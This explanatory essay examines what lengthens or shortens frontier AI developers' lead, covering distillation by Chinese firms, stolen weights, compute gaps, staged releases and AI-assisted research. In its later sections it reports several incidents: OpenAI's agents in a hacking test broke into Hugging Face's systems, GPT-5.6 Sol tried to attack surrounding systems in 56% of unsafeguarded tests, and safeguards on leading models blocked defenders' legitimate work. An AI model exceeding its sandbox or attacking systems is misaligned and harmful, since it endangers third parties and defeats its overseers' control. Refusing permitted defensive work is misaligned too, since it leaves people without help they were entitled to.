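In distillation, a developer has a strong "teacher" model answer questions or work through tasks, then trains a "student" model on the results. The developer pays for each answer once and can reuse it many times. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, gives an example from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

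Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates, from patchy evidence, that distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can cut the computing power needed for broad ability several-fold, and by much more for one narrow skill. Distilling the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 takes only about 4 billion tokens, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But distillation works less well on very small models. R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, while models trained on its outputs scored 72.6% with 32 billion parameters, 55.5% with 7 billion and 28.9% with 1.5 billion.

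US officials think distillation is widespread. According to the legal research institute LawAI, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a joint advisory that September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, often through resellers that hide who the customer is. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

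Some details don't support so strong a conclusion. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, long after R1, so DeepSeek could have used them only for later versions. The agencies also report that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. But Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 for most of June, so it had been publicly available for only about 18 days when Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July. Fable 5's answers could have improved the last stages of K3's training, but K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so Moonshot must have done most of the training before it had those answers.

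China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, though it defended distillation more than it denied it. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry described distillation as a common practice that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted. In private talks in July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but had promised nothing concrete.

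People who know the industry disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Lambert, in Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, thinks it contributed little to K3. Moonshot credits changes to the model's architecture, data and training methods with making K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as K2. To settle the question, someone would have to train the same model with and without the American models' outputs, and only the Chinese companies can do that.

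Distillation may matter less for hacking than for general ability. Axios reported that Z.ai improved GLM-5.3's skill at finding flaws through practice in controlled environments, which doesn't require a teacher model. Safeguards should also make hacking skill harder to distil, since a closed model that refuses to write an attack provides no example to train the student model on. However, the agencies say that Z.ai had taken billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 data by mid-2026, and better general coding ability may have made the practice more effective.

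The agencies advise American companies to look for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. If a company mistook an honest customer for a distiller, that customer would get worse answers without knowing it.

### Competition and the release date

Distillation complicates the earlier result that a release date doesn't change a developer's total lead over open-weight models. That result assumed that the open-weight model would arrive on the same day whatever the developer did. But if open-weight developers learn from the released model, a later release also delays them. Suppose that holding a model back for *d* more months delays the open-weight match by *s* × *d* months, where *s* is between 0 and 1. Then:

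increase in total lead = *s* × *d*

If open-weight developers worked entirely on their own, *s* would be 0, and a two-month release delay would lengthen the internal lead by two months and shorten the open-weight lag by the same amount, leaving the total lead unchanged. If they could make no progress until the release, *s* would be 1 and the total lead would grow by two months. The true value is probably in between, and it depends on more than distillation. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one company jumps ahead and the others work out what it did and copy it. Epoch AI notes that several companies produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, partly because they then knew such models were possible.

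A company that releases a model early because of competition has less time to test it and gives its imitators an earlier start. Competition among open-weight developers also shortens the lag. Within days of K3's launch, Alibaba announced that it would publish the weights of a 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen model, although it had previously kept its largest models closed.

Cheap open-weight models may also slow the leaders down by cutting the profits they can spend on their next models. Lambert expects this effect to be real but too weak to displace OpenAI or Anthropic.

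Companies still delay releases despite competition, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks after AI agents in one of its hacking tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. It did not restart a large training run for later versions until 28 August. Delaying a release lengthens the lead by keeping a finished model away from attackers for longer, while pausing training shortens it by postponing the next internal model and giving competitors time to catch up.

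### Stolen weights

Someone who stole a closed model's weights could use the model as freely as an open-weight one, and the developer's lead over that person would disappear at once. If the thief took an internal model, they could attack the product with a stronger model than the public could use.

Weights are hard to contain once several groups have copies. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first Llama model, and someone posted them online within about a week. In 2026 contractors got access to Mythos Preview without its biology classifiers, but only through a service, so Anthropic could cut them off.

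A government that stole a model would have good reason to keep the theft secret. The developer might then keep planning around a lead of several months, even though it had lost that lead over its most capable adversary. Ordinary criminals would still be waiting for an open-weight model.

### Cheaper training and larger budgets

As training methods and chips improve, training a model to a given level of capability costs less. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), by Pilz, Heim and Brown, describes two effects. More groups can afford to train a model at that level (the access effect), and the leaders can get a better model for the same money (the performance effect). Followers therefore match the leaders' earlier models sooner, but the companies with the most computing power usually discover new capabilities first.

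A rough calculation shows how this could produce a lag. Suppose that a leader has *G* times as much computing power as a follower, that the computing power needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of *e* each year, and that the follower's budget grows by a factor of *b* each year. The follower can afford what the leader has just trained after

ln(*G*) / ln(*e* × *b*) years.

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI, so *G* = 10 is a reasonable starting value. Distillation has the same effect as a smaller *G*. The value *e* = 3 in the table is only illustrative.

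| Effective gap in computing power | Wait with a constant budget | Wait if the budget triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times (no distillation) | 25 months | 13 months |
| 3.3 times (distillation saves two-thirds) | 13 months | 7 months |
| 2 times (distillation saves four-fifths) | 8 months | 4 months |

The last two figures in the right-hand column happen to match the measured lag of four to seven months, but other assumptions would fit just as well. The calculation is more useful for showing how the lag depends on the assumptions. Doubling the leader's advantage in computing power, for example, would lengthen the wait in the right-hand column by about four months.

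It is unclear whether that advantage is growing. In April 2026 Epoch AI guessed that the overall gap had stayed about the same, which would explain why the lag had too. It expected American data-centre construction and US limits on chip exports to China to widen the gap in the next few years. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, had also said that the gap between US and Chinese AI might be widening. On 16 November the US government announced further chip restrictions.

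Chinese companies can get around part of the shortage by smuggling chips or renting them abroad. Lambert points out that they have also had fewer customers to serve, which leaves more of their computing power for training. That advantage may not last, because demand for K3 was so high that Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscriptions. Anthropic argues in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that distillation undermines the export controls, since a company short of chips can benefit from training that somebody else paid for.

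### Early access for defenders

A developer can lengthen its lead over attackers by giving defenders access to a model first. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in Project Glasswing, which included up to $100 million in usage credits. Epoch AI found that the number of serious software flaws recorded for 21 major organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May.

Part of that increase probably came from higher spending, since older models were already good at finding flaws but nobody had spent as much on having them search. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a widely used program that its maintainers had already checked with other AI tools, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The model's clearer advantage was that its reports were more reliable, so people wasted less time checking them. An early-access programme that used a slightly older model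 with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. The public got the model with strict safeguards, while a small group of testers got its advanced hacking abilities. Other defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In a staged release like this, the internal lead in the model's most dangerous skills doesn't fully end when the product goes on sale.

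These programmes depend on keeping attackers out. Chinese companies used resellers to get around regional restrictions, which shows that identity checks can fail, and every approved organisation adds accounts that someone could steal. But the developer can still monitor and close those accounts.

Keeping a model completely internal, as Anthropic did with Model 2, gives stronger protection. Outsiders can't distil a model they can't access, and they may not know what it can do. But the developer gives up sales, and defenders get no help from the model.

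### Delayed weights

Open-weight developers can lengthen the lead by publishing a model's weights later, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Axios reported a two-week delay, and Z.ai's own statements support this. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, the launch post promised the weights "in two weeks", and Z.ai published them on 28 August, 14 days after the announcement. Z.ai said in its release notice that it did the extra evaluation because of the model's advanced cybersecurity capabilities.

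Z.ai delayed only the release of the weights. Customers could already use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's service and coding subscription, where the company could monitor them. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

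The precedent Z.ai set by delaying publication of its model's weights may matter more than the two-week delay itself. Moonshot had planned an 11-day gap between launching K3 and publishing its weights, so Z.ai may have waited only a few days longer than it otherwise would have. Publishing the weights also ended Z.ai's control over the model, as the company acknowledged. The licence requires a security review only from companies with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service, and criminals can ignore the licence.

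### Proposed US limits on Chinese models

After K3's launch, President Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models, the German broadcaster DW reported. Lambert writes that officials had also considered adding Chinese developers to a trade blacklist, and letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach.

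Such limits would do little to lengthen the lead over attackers. Anyone outside the United States could still download the weights, and so could Americans willing to break the rules. Lambert warns that law-abiding American defenders would lose the models while foreign attackers kept them. The limits might slow Chinese developers by reducing their income, or encourage them to keep their best models closed. But in July Xi Jinping publicly committed China's AI industry to open-source models.

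### Sudden jumps

These forces change the lead unevenly. The clearest example is Mythos Preview, which jumped seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's hacking index (90% interval: 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5, released the same month, was two to three months ahead. The index mostly measures exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack.

However, an early internal version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5. The April version was therefore ahead of the early one by roughly four months of ordinary progress. If Anthropic's staff received that early version on 24 February, Anthropic made this progress in about six weeks. A company can thus have a model well before the model has its most important skill. For exploit development, Anthropic's 15-week internal lead with Mythos Preview could have been as short as nine weeks.

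A jump lengthens the lead of the company that makes it and can wipe out a rival's. It also makes forecasts unreliable. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) notes that in May, ten weeks before K3 appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking capabilities. K3 is weak evidence against his estimate, because it rivalled the best American models on general tests but was well behind them at hacking. The stronger evidence is GLM-5.3, which took less than five months to roughly match Mythos Preview at building complete attacks, although its lag on Epoch AI's broader hacking index was still within Amodei's range, at the low end.

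### Whether AI-assisted research will widen the lead

AI could lengthen the lead by speeding up the research that produces better AI. The developer with the best internal model gets that help first, and the one with the most computing power can run the most copies. In April, Epoch AI thought these gains were noticeable at most but could later widen the gap between rich and poor developers, even if their relative budgets stayed the same.

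Faster research may make a lead more valuable without making it longer. Suppose a follower repeats everything the leader does, six months later. At a certain level of capability, AI doubles the speed of the leader's research. The follower reaches the same level six months later and also speeds up, but by then the leader has made what used to be a year's progress. The follower is still six months behind, but the difference in capability is twice as large as before. An internal model two months ahead would likewise have the advantage that a four-month lead used to give, which should help it find more attacks. The lead would grow in months only if followers couldn't get the same speed-up, perhaps because they lacked the computing power.

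The evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is mixed. The forecasting group AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research. All the update's contributors now thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

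Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) said Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and it credited Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said a major factor in its recent gains was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026).

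The two accounts from Google DeepMind could both be true if AI contributed a great deal while other sources of progress slowed, leaving the overall pace unchanged. But the October report deserves more weight than a remark in an interview because it is based on measurements. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025, which suggests that the pace may also differ between companies. So there is little reason yet to assume that AI-assisted research has lengthened every developer's lead, but Anthropic may be gaining more capability in each month of its lead.

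### Whether a longer lead is desirable

A longer lead gives developers more time to test safeguards and defenders more time to prepare. Even Lambert, who supports open-weight models, calls their lag behind closed models a "natural buffer". He thinks the safest arrangement is for people to have controlled access to the best models several months before similar weights become public. He opposes heavy regulation to extend the lag, partly because such regulation might persuade people that they no longer need to prepare.

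One objection is that defenders also have to wait. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, safeguards stopped leading American models from helping, so the company used the open-weight GLM-5.2. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, sees this as a case for open weights, because the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Z.ai makes a similar argument and says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them of critical or high severity.

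Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI thinks Delangue's argument is overstated. He argues that attackers may benefit first when both sides get the same model, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. When SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking tasks, the model refused none of them, which makes it useful to criminals, as it was to Hugging Face.

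Much of the disagreement is about whether defenders can get help without public weights. Z.ai offers to scan open-source projects for flaws, which it could do through its own service. A developer can also give large organisations a closed model with fewer restrictions, as in Glasswing. But the victim of a break-in needs help within hours and may not belong to any such programme. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to hinder more legitimate work at launch than it ultimately intended. Developers could weaken the case for open weights by approving defenders in advance and giving victims emergency access, though a small hospital would still need someone who knew how to use the model.

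A longer lead also gives a few companies, and the governments that regulate them, more power to decide who can use the best tools. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 model releases by four American companies. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the European Union and 7% in the United Kingdom, usually because of local regulation. In the first five months of 2026, they delayed or withheld no public releases in either place, but they reserved several models for selected organisations. Then US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than Europe's own rules. A European hospital or bank that relied on such a model for its defence could lose access because of a US government decision.

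A longer internal lead means developers use their strongest models for longer before most outsiders can examine them. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test, and OpenAI's later tests suggested that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it. When OpenAI recreated the conditions without those safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. A model can therefore be more dangerous inside the company than after its release. Developers can reduce that risk without giving up their lead by applying the safeguards on their public products to internal work wherever possible, and by letting independent testers examine models before the public can use them.
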